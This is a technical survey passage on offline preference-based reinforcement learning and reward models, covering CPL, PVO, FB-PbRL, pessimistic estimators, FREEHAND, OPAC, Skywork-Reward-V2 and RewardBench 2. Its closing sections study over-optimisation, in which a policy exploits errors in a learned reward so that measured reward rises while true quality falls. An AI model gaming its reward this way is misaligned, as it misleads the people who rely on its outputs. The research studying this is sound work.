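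To see how using a learned reward affects performance, Kang and colleagues also trained a similar transformer policy with one. Over nine hopper, walker and half-cheetah datasets with scripted labels, OPPO averaged 79.7 and the reward-based version 75.9. All of the advantage came from the three hopper datasets. These results used 50,000 comparisons. With 1,000, OPPO's score on the medium-replay hopper dataset fell from 88.9 to 60.4, although Kang and colleagues describe it as robust to the number of labels.

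### Contrastive preference learning: no Q-function either

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains only a policy. It assumes that the judge compares regret instead of total reward, a model that Knox and colleagues introduced in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They argue that preferences based on regret can identify the reward function in cases where preferences based on total reward cannot.

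A clip's negative regret is the sum of its actions' advantages under the best policy. The method, CPL, uses a version of reinforcement learning that also favours varied behaviour, with a strength of α. In this version, the best policy π\* satisfies

A\*(s, a) = α ln π\*(a | s),

where A\* is the advantage. The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace the advantages in the preference model. Suppose α is 1 and there is no discounting. If the policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, their product is 0.3. If the product for clip B is 0.1, the model gives A a 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 probability of being preferred. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the labels. No constant can creep in, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1. DPO is the special case in which both clips consist of one action from the same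 state.

CPL needs neither next states nor unlabelled recordings, but with a small dataset, two policies can fit the labels equally well even if one of them often chooses actions that no recording contains. For example, doubling both products, from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.2, leaves the prediction at 0.75. Hejna and colleagues address this by multiplying the rejected clip's log-probabilities by a number below 1. With 0.5, the predicted probability for A is 0.49 for the original products and 0.57 for the doubled ones, so training favours the policy that stays closer to the recorded actions.

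CPL benefits from many comparisons per clip. Hejna and colleagues compared it with implicit Q-learning on a learned reward across six Meta-World tasks. CPL did better on five when each clip appeared in only one comparison, and its lead grew when a program compared every clip with every other. 2,500 clips give about 3.1 million pairs, which a person could supply only by ranking the clips. With camera images as input and one comparison per clip, the two methods did about equally well, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. The program labelled the clips by comparing their regret, which is how CPL assumes the judge compares them. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL's loss.

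To apply CPL to Kim and colleagues' human labels, Hejna and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two whole clips the judge would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs from the archive. This version of CPL therefore needed unlabelled recordings and a second network. The table compares the three methods on these labels.

| Recordings | IPL | CPL | OPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 73.6 | 72.4 | 93.1 |
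| Hopper, mixed | 74.5 | 109.1 | 107.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 59.9 | 48.3 | 74.9 |
| Walker, mixed | 108.5 | 109.2 | 106.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did badly on the walker's medium-replay recordings because one person labelled them using fixed rules that may not follow regret. OPPO has the highest average, but it uses a different kind of policy network, so its lead may have little to do with having no reward network. Its score of 93.1 on the first dataset is also surprising, because 500 human labels gave a better result there than 50,000 scripted ones.

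### Keeping the reward network but changing the loss

Removing the reward network may not be necessary to limit the damage from its mistakes. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, keep it and change how the Q-function learns from it. Ordinary Q-learning tries to match the predicted reward at every step, although the comparisons contain information only about differences between totals. Kang and Oh's method, PVO, matches those differences instead. For two clips A and B, its loss is

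((R_Q(A) − R_Q(B)) − (R̂(A) − R̂(B)))²,

where R_Q is the total reward that the Q-function implies, calculated as in IPL, and R̂ is the total that the reward network predicts. If the implied totals are 8 and 5 and the predicted totals are 3 and 1, the loss is (3 − 2)² = 1. A constant added to every reward has no effect, so PVO doesn't need IPL's penalty. The reward network's predictions also give the Q-function a finite difference to match, which keeps the implied rewards from growing without limit.

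On Choi and colleagues' Meta-World recordings, PVO had a higher average success rate than IPL, Preference Transformer and implicit Q-learning with an ordinary reward network. The comparison with implicit Q-learning is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in the loss for Q. PVO's loss also improved two other offline algorithms. Kang and Oh argue that it helps because it spreads a reward error over the whole clip, whereas ordinary Q-learning can amplify the error as it passes values from step to step.

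Reported training times weaken the argument that IPL saves time by removing the reward network. Training a reward network on 1,000 comparisons took less than a minute, while training the value functions and the policy took more than two hours.

PVO needs both labelled and unlabelled pairs of clips. Kang and Oh prove that halving the policy's permitted shortfall requires about four times as many of each. But the guarantee holds only if the data cover every policy that some candidate Q-function would recommend, which is a form of all-policy coverage.

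### Learning the environment before the task

Yang, Hsu and colleagues do most of the training before they use any labels. Their method, FB-PbRL, first learns from unlabelled recordings how often a policy will visit each state in the future, giving less weight to later visits. It can then calculate Q-values for any reward function by multiplying each state's discounted visit count by its reward and adding the results. If an action leads to 3 discounted visits to a state with reward 2 and 0.5 to a state with reward 1, its Q-value is 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5.

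There are too many states to store every count, so the method approximates each count by the dot product of two learned vectors. The forward vector F depends on the current state, the action and the task, and the backward vector B depends on the state visited. A third vector, z, describes the task, and the Q-value is the dot product of F and z. After pre-training, the labels are needed only to determine z, which typically has a few hundred numbers.

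To find z, Yang, Hsu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in B. If those numbers are also uncorrelated and equally scaled across the recordings, which pre-training roughly ensures, z is the list of weights. The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair of clips then becomes

−ln logistic(z · B̄(preferred) − z · B̄(rejected)),

where B̄ is the average of B over a clip. The paper describes this as learning without a reward model, but z · B is a linear reward function, and z has the same role as the weights in Bayesian REX. In practice, the method replaces the dot products with cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. The predicted probability of a preference therefore never exceeds 0.88, and consistent labels can't inflate the rewards.

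Yang, Hsu and colleagues tested the method on 16 DeepMind Control Suite tasks with 2,000 scripted comparisons each. The recordings came from a program that sought out unfamiliar states, so they contain little skilled behaviour. Each row of the table shows the average return over four tasks, calculated from the individual results, out of a possible 1,000. The last column is for the full method, which keeps training F and B while it searches for z.

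| Tasks | OPPO | OPRL | LiRE | FB-PbRL, search for z only | FB-PbRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 251 | 276 | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 247 | 254 | 232 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 569 | 631 | 379 | 663 | 847 |
| Moving a point to a corner | 24 | 337 | 102 | 69 | 571 |

OPPO, which has no reward network, did no better here than OPRL, which has one. FB-PbRL's advantage also comes partly from pre-training. When Yang, Hsu and colleagues kept the pre-training but used an ordinary learned reward for the later stage, the averages were 537 for the half-cheetah, 601 for the walker and 714 for the four-legged robot. So pre-training accounts for most of the improvement over the older methods on the first two, while dropping the separate reward model added more for the four-legged robot.

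Pre-training also reduces the number of labels needed. Returns for the four-legged robot fell by only about 10% with 200 comparisons instead of 2,000. The evidence from human labels is thinner. On two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 and 89.0, while An and colleagues' method, which also trains a policy without a reward model, scored 76.3 and 75.1 respectively. On a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL scored 71.2 and LiRE scored 70.0.

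Labels can't make up for a shortage of recordings that reach a given place. In the point-moving tasks, the full method scored 927, 598 and 753 for three corners but only 6 for the bottom right. Yang, Hsu and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the small share of recordings that go there.

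## How much the data must cover: pessimistic estimators

FB-PbRL failed to reach the bottom-right corner because few recordings go there. Preference labels can leave the same kind of gap, since even a very large dataset reveals little about a behaviour that appears in only a few comparisons. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that a policy optimised for the most likely reward function can earn at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best policy, however many comparisons there are. For a pessimistic policy based on the same labels, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

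### Error along the compared directions

Zhu and colleagues start with one-step choices, such as a language model's response to a prompt. As in Bayesian REX, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, θ · φ. *Maximum likelihood estimation* finds the weights θ̂ that make the judge's choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry cross-entropy loss. A *greedy* policy always gives the response with the highest estimated reward.

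A comparison carries information only about the features in which the two responses differ. Write x_i for the difference between the feature lists in pair i, and θ\* for the true weights. Zhu and colleagues measure the error as

√((1/n) Σ_i (x_i · (θ̂ − θ\*))²),

which is the typical error in the predicted reward gap between two responses that the judge compared. Apart from a small regularisation term, this error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

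√((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n)),

where d is the number of features and γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap the model allows. The slope matters because a judge who almost always prefers the same response reveals little about how much better it is. Raising the largest gap from 1 to 4 lowers the slope from 0.20 to 0.018, and the bound then requires over 120 times as many comparisons.

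This error can be tiny even when the estimate for a particular response is far off. Suppose a judge compares response a with response b 990 times and response c with b 10 times. Responses a and c each have one feature of their own, and b has none, so b's reward is zero. Then 99% of the comparisons concern a's weight and 1% concern c's. The uncertainty about each response is 1 divided by the square root of its share, which is about 1.0 for a and 10 for c. In general, the uncertainty about a response with feature vector φ is √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where Σ is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the stored pairs.

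*Pessimistic maximum likelihood* multiplies this uncertainty by a factor f and subtracts the result from the estimated reward:

score = θ̂ · φ − f √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

The score is the lowest reward that any weights in a confidence region around θ̂ give the response. The factor f shrinks as 1/√n. Suppose it is 4/√n, or 0.126 for 1,000 comparisons. If the judge preferred a to b in 60% of 990 comparisons and c to b in 7 of the other 10, the estimated rewards are 0.41 for a and 0.85 for c, so the greedy policy chooses c. Subtracting the penalties of 0.13 and 1.26 gives pessimistic scores of 0.28 and −0.42, so the pessimistic policy chooses a. If 100 of the 1,000 comparisons had concerned c, with the same win rates, the pessimistic scores would have been 0.27 and 0.45, and both policies would have chosen c.

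### The counterexample

The example behind the 0.1 result has one prompt and four possible actions. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. No action uses the third feature, which is there because the weights must add up to zero. The judge compares actions 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and actions 2 and 3 in the remaining one.

| Action | Features | True reward | Estimate after a misleading answer |
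|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Nearly all the labels compare actions 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature, so these labels concern only its weight. One comparison, of actions 2 and 3, concerns the first weight. Action 3 is better by 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model the judge still prefers action 2 with probability 0.27. When that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights allows, which gives the estimates in the last column (for large n). The greedy policy then chooses action 1 and loses 1.0 compared with action 4. With many comparisons the expected loss is therefore about 0.27, and the proof uses the simpler figure of 0.1.

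The pessimistic policy avoids this. If f is again 4/√n, the penalty for action 1 stays near 4, because the uncertainty about it is about √n, and its score is about −2.5. The uncertainty about action 4 is about 1. With 10,000 comparisons, its penalty is 0.04 and its score is 0.06, so the policy chooses it. With only 100 comparisons, the penalty is 0.4, and the policy falls back on action 3, losing only 0.1 in reward. The data cover action 4, even though nobody compared it with anything, because its features equal the difference between those of actions 1 and 2. This coverage depends entirely on the reward being linear.

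Adding comparisons does not help the greedy policy in this example because every added comparison is between actions 1 and 2. If a fixed 1% of the comparisons were between actions 2 and 3, the greedy policy would eventually choose correctly. The example is therefore a reason not to rely on the total number of labels, but it does not show that greedy policies fail on every large dataset. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. As the number of comparisons grew, the error along the compared directions shrank and the pessimistic policy's shortfall fell towards zero, but the greedy policy did not improve.

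The general guarantee depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy. In the earlier example, that uncertainty is about 1 if a is the best response and 10 if c is, so the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons when c is best. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, when there are enough features, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

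### Uncertainty relative to what?

We can learn only differences in reward from comparisons, so a penalty on a single response's reward needs a reference point. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight of the shared first feature, so the uncertainty about each response's own reward is unbounded. Subtracting the second response's features from both removes the shared feature, and the remaining uncertainty is at most 1.

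The choice of reference can change which response a pessimistic policy chooses, although it doesn't affect a greedy policy. In the example with 990 and 10 comparisons, b was the reference. If c is the reference instead, c's score is 0 with no penalty. The estimated reward of a relative to c is −0.44, and its penalty is now 1.27, because a and c are linked only through b, and c was compared with b only ten times. The pessimistic policy then chooses c, the response with the least evidence. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common features in the data as the reference, which here are b's.

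Their formula also requires fixed features. For non-linear rewards, they could prove only a weaker bound, with a term that does not shrink to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

### FREEHAND: the worst plausible reward

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to general classes of reward functions, including neural networks and rewards that depend on a whole episode. Their method, FREEHAND, works as follows:

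1. It finds the reward function in the class that makes the judge's choices most probable.
2. It keeps every reward function that explains the choices almost as well. These form the *confidence set*.
3. For each policy, it finds the reward function in the set that makes the policy's expected total look worst compared with a reference.
4. It selects the policy for which this worst case is best.

If the environment's dynamics are unknown, FREEHAND builds a second confidence set of models that fit the recorded transitions and takes the worst case over both sets.

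Step 3 subtracts the reference's expected total because a reward function can have a low total just because of a constant that the comparisons can't determine. Suppose the set contains two reward functions, and policy X behaves much like the recordings while policy Y does not.

| | Reference | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total under reward function 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total under reward function 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

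The worst totals are 2 for X and 3 for Y, so without a reference the method would choose Y. Both worst cases come from reward function 1 because all its totals are low, so the possibility that Y is bad has no influence. Subtracting the reference's total gives X a score of 1 under both functions, and gives Y a score of 2 under function 1 and −2 under function 2. The worst cases are now 1 for X and −2 for Y, so the method chooses X.

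Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recorded behaviour as the reference. If the class of reward functions contains the true one, then with high probability the learned policy is at least as good on average as that behaviour.

### The coverage coefficient

To do better than the recordings, FREEHAND needs data that cover a better policy, the *target*. For a candidate reward function r, let e_r(A, B) be its error in the gap between episodes A and B:

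e_r(A, B) = (r\*(A) − r\*(B)) − (r(A) − r(B)),

where r\* is the true reward. The *coverage coefficient* is

C = max over r of E[e_r(target, reference)] / √E[e_r(stored pair)²],

or zero if this is negative. The numerator is the average error in the target's lead over the reference, and the denominator is the typical error on pairs like those the judge compared. If some reward function errs by 0.1 on such pairs but by 0.5 on the target's lead, the ratio is 5.

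Zhan and colleagues proved that FREEHAND's shortfall compared with the target is at most a constant times

C κ √(ln(N/δ) / n),

where N measures the size of the class of reward functions and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward gaps. A coefficient of 5 instead of 1 therefore requires 25 times as many comparisons. A narrower class of reward functions can lower C, because fewer functions can fit the stored pairs and still be wrong about the target. For linear rewards, the bound matches Zhu and colleagues' result except for logarithmic factors.

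The factor κ can make the bound very loose for long episodes. If total rewards can differ by 10, κ is about 22,000, and the required number of comparisons grows with the square of κ.

### What comparisons can hide

If the class contains every possible reward function and the reference is the recorded behaviour, the coverage coefficient can be as large as √C_tr. Here C_tr is the largest ratio of a complete episode's frequency under the target to its frequency in the recordings. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning can often rely on C_st, the same ratio for single states and actions, which is usually far smaller. In Jiang and Xie's example of a robot with ten random choices, C_st is 2 and C_tr is 1,024.

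Zhan and colleagues proved that a small C_st is not enough for comparisons of complete episodes, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. Their example has one state and two actions, here called up and down, and only the last two steps matter. One possible reward function gives a reward of 1 for each "up" in those steps, and the other gives 1 for each "down".

| Last two actions | Share of recordings | Total if "up" pays | Total if "down" pays |
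|---|---|---|---|
| Up, down | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Down, up | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Up, up | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Down, down | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Every recorded episode has a total reward of 1 under both reward functions, so the judge picks either episode in a pair with equal probability, and no number of choices can distinguish the two functions. Any policy must lose at least 1 under one of them. Yet each action makes up half the data at both steps, so C_st is only 2. If the recordings included the reward at each step, a single recording would identify the right function.

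The missing episodes make C_tr infinite in this example. Another proposition in the paper gives the gap between the two ratios as C_st raised to the power of the episode length, but the example in its proof also makes C_tr infinite. For rewards that depend on the whole episode, a lower bound shows that FREEHAND's dependence on C_tr is nearly optimal once there are enough comparisons.

Asking the judge a different question can avoid the problem. Zhan and colleagues also consider a judge who compares two actions in the same state by their Q-values under the best policy. The learner estimates each action's advantage and chooses the highest, without pessimism. The data then have to cover only the states that the best policy visits, with both its actions and the alternatives in those states. The proof also assumes that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare. If the best action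 always leads by some minimum amount, halving the shortfall requires only about twice as many comparisons, instead of four times as many. But this judge has to foresee the long-term results of a single action, which is much harder than comparing two finished episodes.

### The 2026 result on episode-level labels

By contrast, the guarantee that Ren and Xie proved for comparisons of complete episodes needs only the ratio for single states and actions to be finite. They write C_sa for its largest value over all steps, states and actions, with the best policy as the target. Their method, OPAC, repeats two steps:

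1. For the current policy, it finds a reward function and a Q-function that together make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded actions. It adds penalties if the reward function explains the preferences poorly or if the two functions violate the Bellman equation.
2. It multiplies the probability of each action by e^(Q/η), where η is a constant, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

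At the end, it keeps all the policies from these rounds and picks one at random for each new episode. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the episode has H steps, the main part of the shortfall is at most proportional to

H² √(C_sa / n).

For a given shortfall, doubling the episode length thus requires 16 times as many comparisons, or 4 times as many if the permitted shortfall doubles too. The bound omits logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the Bradley–Terry model over totals from 0 to H. These constants may matter a great deal for long episodes, since the corresponding factor κ in FREEHAND's bound grows exponentially with the largest total. The theorem assumes that the chosen classes contain the true reward function and suitable Q-functions, and that the program solves the first step exactly.

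This result seems to contradict the 2023 lower bound, in which C_st plays the same role as C_sa. The two probably differ because they make different assumptions about how the recordings were made. Ren and Xie assume that a single policy made all of them, choosing each action from the current state alone. In the example with "up" and "down", the last action is always the opposite of the one before, even though the state is the same. A single policy that met Ren and Xie's assumption and picked each action half the time would also produce "up, up" and "down, down", each in a quarter of the episodes. Comparing those two would soon show which action earns more reward.

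The proof relies on an inequality that turns errors on recorded episodes into a limit on errors for the target policy. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, introduced it, and Ren and Xie use an improved version. For any function of the state and action, such as a reward function's error at each step, it states that

(average sum under the target)² ≤ H · C_sa · (average squared sum in the recordings).

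In the example, the difference between the two reward functions sums to 2 over "up, up", −2 over "down, down" and 0 over the mixed episodes. If all four endings are equally common, the average squared sum in the recordings is 2. The squared sum for a target that always goes up is 4, which is below the limit of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for two-step episodes. In the 2023 example, the average squared sum in the recordings is zero, so the inequality fails.

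Real archives can violate the assumption of a single policy. Suppose one operator always goes up and then down, and another always goes down and then up. Each follows a policy of the permitted kind, but pooling their recordings in equal parts gives exactly the 2023 example. Adding the previous action to the state would make the pooled data look as if one policy had produced them, but the data would then lack "up after up", and C_sa would be infinite. D4RL's medium-replay recordings come from a policy that changed during training, so the theorem does not directly apply to them either.

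The result also depends on adding up the rewards from each step. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which an episode succeeds only if every step succeeds, and each recording is labeled as a success or failure instead of being compared with another. They constructed cases where C_sa is at most 2 but any method needs a number of recordings that grows as 2^H. For 20 steps, their bound implies that a shortfall below one eighth requires at least about 262,000 recordings. Almost every recording in these cases is a failure, and the label doesn't show which step failed. They also identified ways of combining step rewards for which the required number grows only polynomially with H. These must keep differences between step rewards visible in both the episode's outcome and the targets for the Q-function.

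### From the proofs to working programs

The likelihood step in FREEHAND is ordinary reward-model training. The hard part is the search for the policy with the best worst case, because each candidate policy needs its own search through the confidence set. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set with a penalty on reward functions that explain the labels poorly:

max over π, min over r of J(π; r) − J(reference; r) − β Σ_i ln P_r(label i),

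where J is the expected total reward, P_r(label i) is the probability that r gives to the judge's i-th choice, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The program alternates between adjusting the policy to raise this number and adjusting the reward function to lower it. Each adjustment requires new episodes of the current policy, so a learner without access to the environment has to generate them in a learned model. Zhan and colleagues report no experiments with this procedure.

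Zhu and colleagues suggest that existing offline algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and ATAC, approximate the pessimistic approach, as do penalties that keep a language model close to its original version. They also cite OPRL's results as support for pessimism. However, these algorithms apply pessimism to actions that are rare in the recordings, whereas the theory applies it to behaviour that is rare in the comparisons. An action may occur thousands of times in the recordings without appearing in any labelled clip. Conservative Q-learning would then do little to lower the action's estimated value, however unreliable its learned reward is. Sim-OPRL comes closer to the theory because it also penalises its final policy where the reward models disagree.

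Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2025) use a stricter rule in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies*. Their method, PRC, trains a reward model and then searches only among policies whose actions have support in the data. They argue that states and actions without such support let the policy exploit the learned reward and make reinforcement learning harder. They report high learning efficiency on several robot-control datasets.

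Such a restriction doesn't distinguish between well-tested and barely tested actions once both are allowed. In the example with three responses, c occurs in ten comparisons. If that is enough for the rule to allow c, the policy can still choose it because of its seven wins, whereas pessimistic maximum likelihood would lower its estimated reward. If the rule excludes c, the policy can't choose it, however high its estimated reward. Restricting the policy to recorded behaviour can also produce good scores with a poor reward function, as the survival instinct did, so a test of PRC needs the control with zero or constant rewards.

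Even a policy that uses only recorded actions can behave poorly, because it can join pieces of different recordings, as OPRL's robot did to complete its circuit. If the reward model overrates a few steps, the algorithm may join pieces that lead to those steps. One possible safeguard, return regularisation, would combine two training signals. A Q-function would favour individual actions with high predicted value, while a second signal would favour behaviour from recordings with a high total predicted reward. The second signal would limit how far the policy can follow an isolated overestimate. This safeguard would still be indirect, because a recording's predicted total can also be too high, and neither signal accounts for how many comparisons support it.

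## Language-model reward models trained on stored comparisons

Zhu and colleagues began their analysis of pessimism with a one-step choice, in which a language model responds to a prompt. The largest stored preference datasets contain choices of this kind. Each record holds a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. The two responses replace the two segments, and the reward model scores each response as a whole instead of adding up rewards over steps.

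### From a language model to a score

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers that depends on all the text so far, and its last layer turns the final list into a prediction of the next token. To build a reward model, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers remove that layer and put a weighted sum in its place:

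r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and h(x, y) is the list of numbers at the last token. The formula has the same form as the reward in Bayesian REX, but training usually adjusts the whole network, not just the weights w. The loss is again the Bradley–Terry cross-entropy.

As in direct preference optimisation, the labels determine scores only up to a separate constant for each prompt, so scores for different prompts can't be compared. If a recipe written for one prompt scores 3 and a poem written for another scores 1, that doesn't mean the recipe is the better piece of writing.

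Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI got more pairs from each prompt when they trained InstructGPT, a 2022 language model whose training procedure many later projects followed. Their labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs share many responses, and the reward model overfitted when training mixed them with pairs from other prompts as if they were independent. The team therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together. This also saved computation, because nine responses need nine passes through the network, whereas 36 separate pairs would need 72.

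Developers use the trained reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy generates n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, usually with PPO, training changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In both cases, the reward model scores responses that no judge has compared.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: forty million public pairs

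Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected an unusually large set of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs that passed their filters. Over 99% of the collected pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. Information seeking and coding make up more than 70% of the prompts, and over 95% of the pairs are in English.

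Human labour went into the first of two stages, which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Each round worked as follows:

1. People checked some of the pairs, which became the "gold" set. They followed guidelines that language models had drafted for each pair.
2. A reward model trained on "silver" pairs, which language models had labelled, and the gold set measured its accuracy.
3. For each gold pair, the program looked for similar unchecked pairs. It took eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong. If the model gave the right answer a probability p, it took 8(1 − p), rounded up.
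4. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and the program combined their votes.

Under the third rule, a correct prediction with a probability of 0.6 adds four new pairs, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only one, so the new labels concentrate on the model's weak points. This resembles active selection from recordings, except that language models label most of the pairs.

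The second stage collected no new human labels. The program kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label; otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A second reward model, trained only on the human-checked pairs, provided another filter. A label passed only if it agreed with this model and with either the language models or the first reward model.

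Fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs (under 2%) went through full human checking. The true number may be much lower, because fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. The annotators could use search engines and language models as long as they made the final decision themselves, so even the gold labels are partly a product of AI.

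Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested how much each part of the procedure contributed in the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, the gain from human checking depended heavily on the guidelines and tools annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Those with the drafted guidelines raised it to 72.1, and those with both guidelines and outside tools raised it to 74.2.

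Adding more preference pairs helped very little unless they were filtered. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the much smaller initial set did not improve the reward model. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The second stage has the same weakness as pseudo-labelling, because a reward model helps to choose the data for its successor. When people judged a random sample of the filter's decisions, they agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. With an earlier Skywork reward model as the only filter, the figures were 69% and 57%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them to the training data for an experimental version of the 8-billion-parameter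 model, which improved its scores further.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test for reward models, built from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth part, "ties", has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers' scores should exceed the spread among the right answers' scores.

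The table shows results from Malik and colleagues. LMUnit checks a response against written criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose language model instructed to judge.

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Factuality | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 84.1 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion | 82.1 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
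| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| First Skywork model, 8 billion | 73.1 | 42.5 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 |

The first and last rows use the same model size and loss, so the new data probably account for most of the 11-point gain. The version with reversed labels reached 86.5. The model is weakest on precise instructions, such as answering without a particular letter, where it picks the wrong response a third of the time.

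The 2025 model was still competitive a year later. In a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM*, it scored 84.1, against 71.0 for a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before judging. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compared a Skywork reward model with a method that learns written criteria for a language model to apply. Skywork had the higher average over three benchmarks, 90.3 to 87.2, but the written criteria scored higher on precise instructions, 81.9 to 64.1. A program or checklist can test such instructions one at a time, whereas a reward model combines them with everything else in the response into a single score. The general-purpose judge in the table dates from 2025, so its score is weak evidence of how the latest language models would do.

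Accuracy is lower when the labels come from ordinary users. On 16,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model agreed with the human choice 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier model of the same type. Some of the remaining errors must come from disagreement among the visitors, which no single reward function can reproduce.

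### When measured reward rises and quality falls

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but a policy's responses change as it is trained on the reward model. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and if few of the stored comparisons contain similar responses, nothing corrects the error. The measured reward can then keep rising while the quality of the responses falls, an effect called *over-optimisation*.

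Researchers had often seen overoptimisation of reward models, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy's score and used the gold model's score to measure the true reward.

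They measured how far the policy had moved with the *KL divergence*. For each response that the new policy writes, take the natural logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the original one, and then average over responses. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in true reward followed

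gain = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
gain = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The first term describes the early improvement and the second the growing damage.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, choosing the best of 6 responses raises the true reward by about 0.8, and choosing the best of 1,400 raises it by 1.25, the maximum. Choosing the best of 60,000 raises it by only 1.16, although it gives the highest measured reward of the three. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

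Random error alone can't explain the fall. If true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average is really 2 points better on average, so a higher score still indicates a better response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed an actual decline, so the errors must be more harmful than this. Errors that grow as responses become less like the training pairs would fit, and we would expect poor coverage to produce them.

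More comparisons helped only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same true reward as one, while four times as many comparisons gave substantially more. Larger reward models also did better. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

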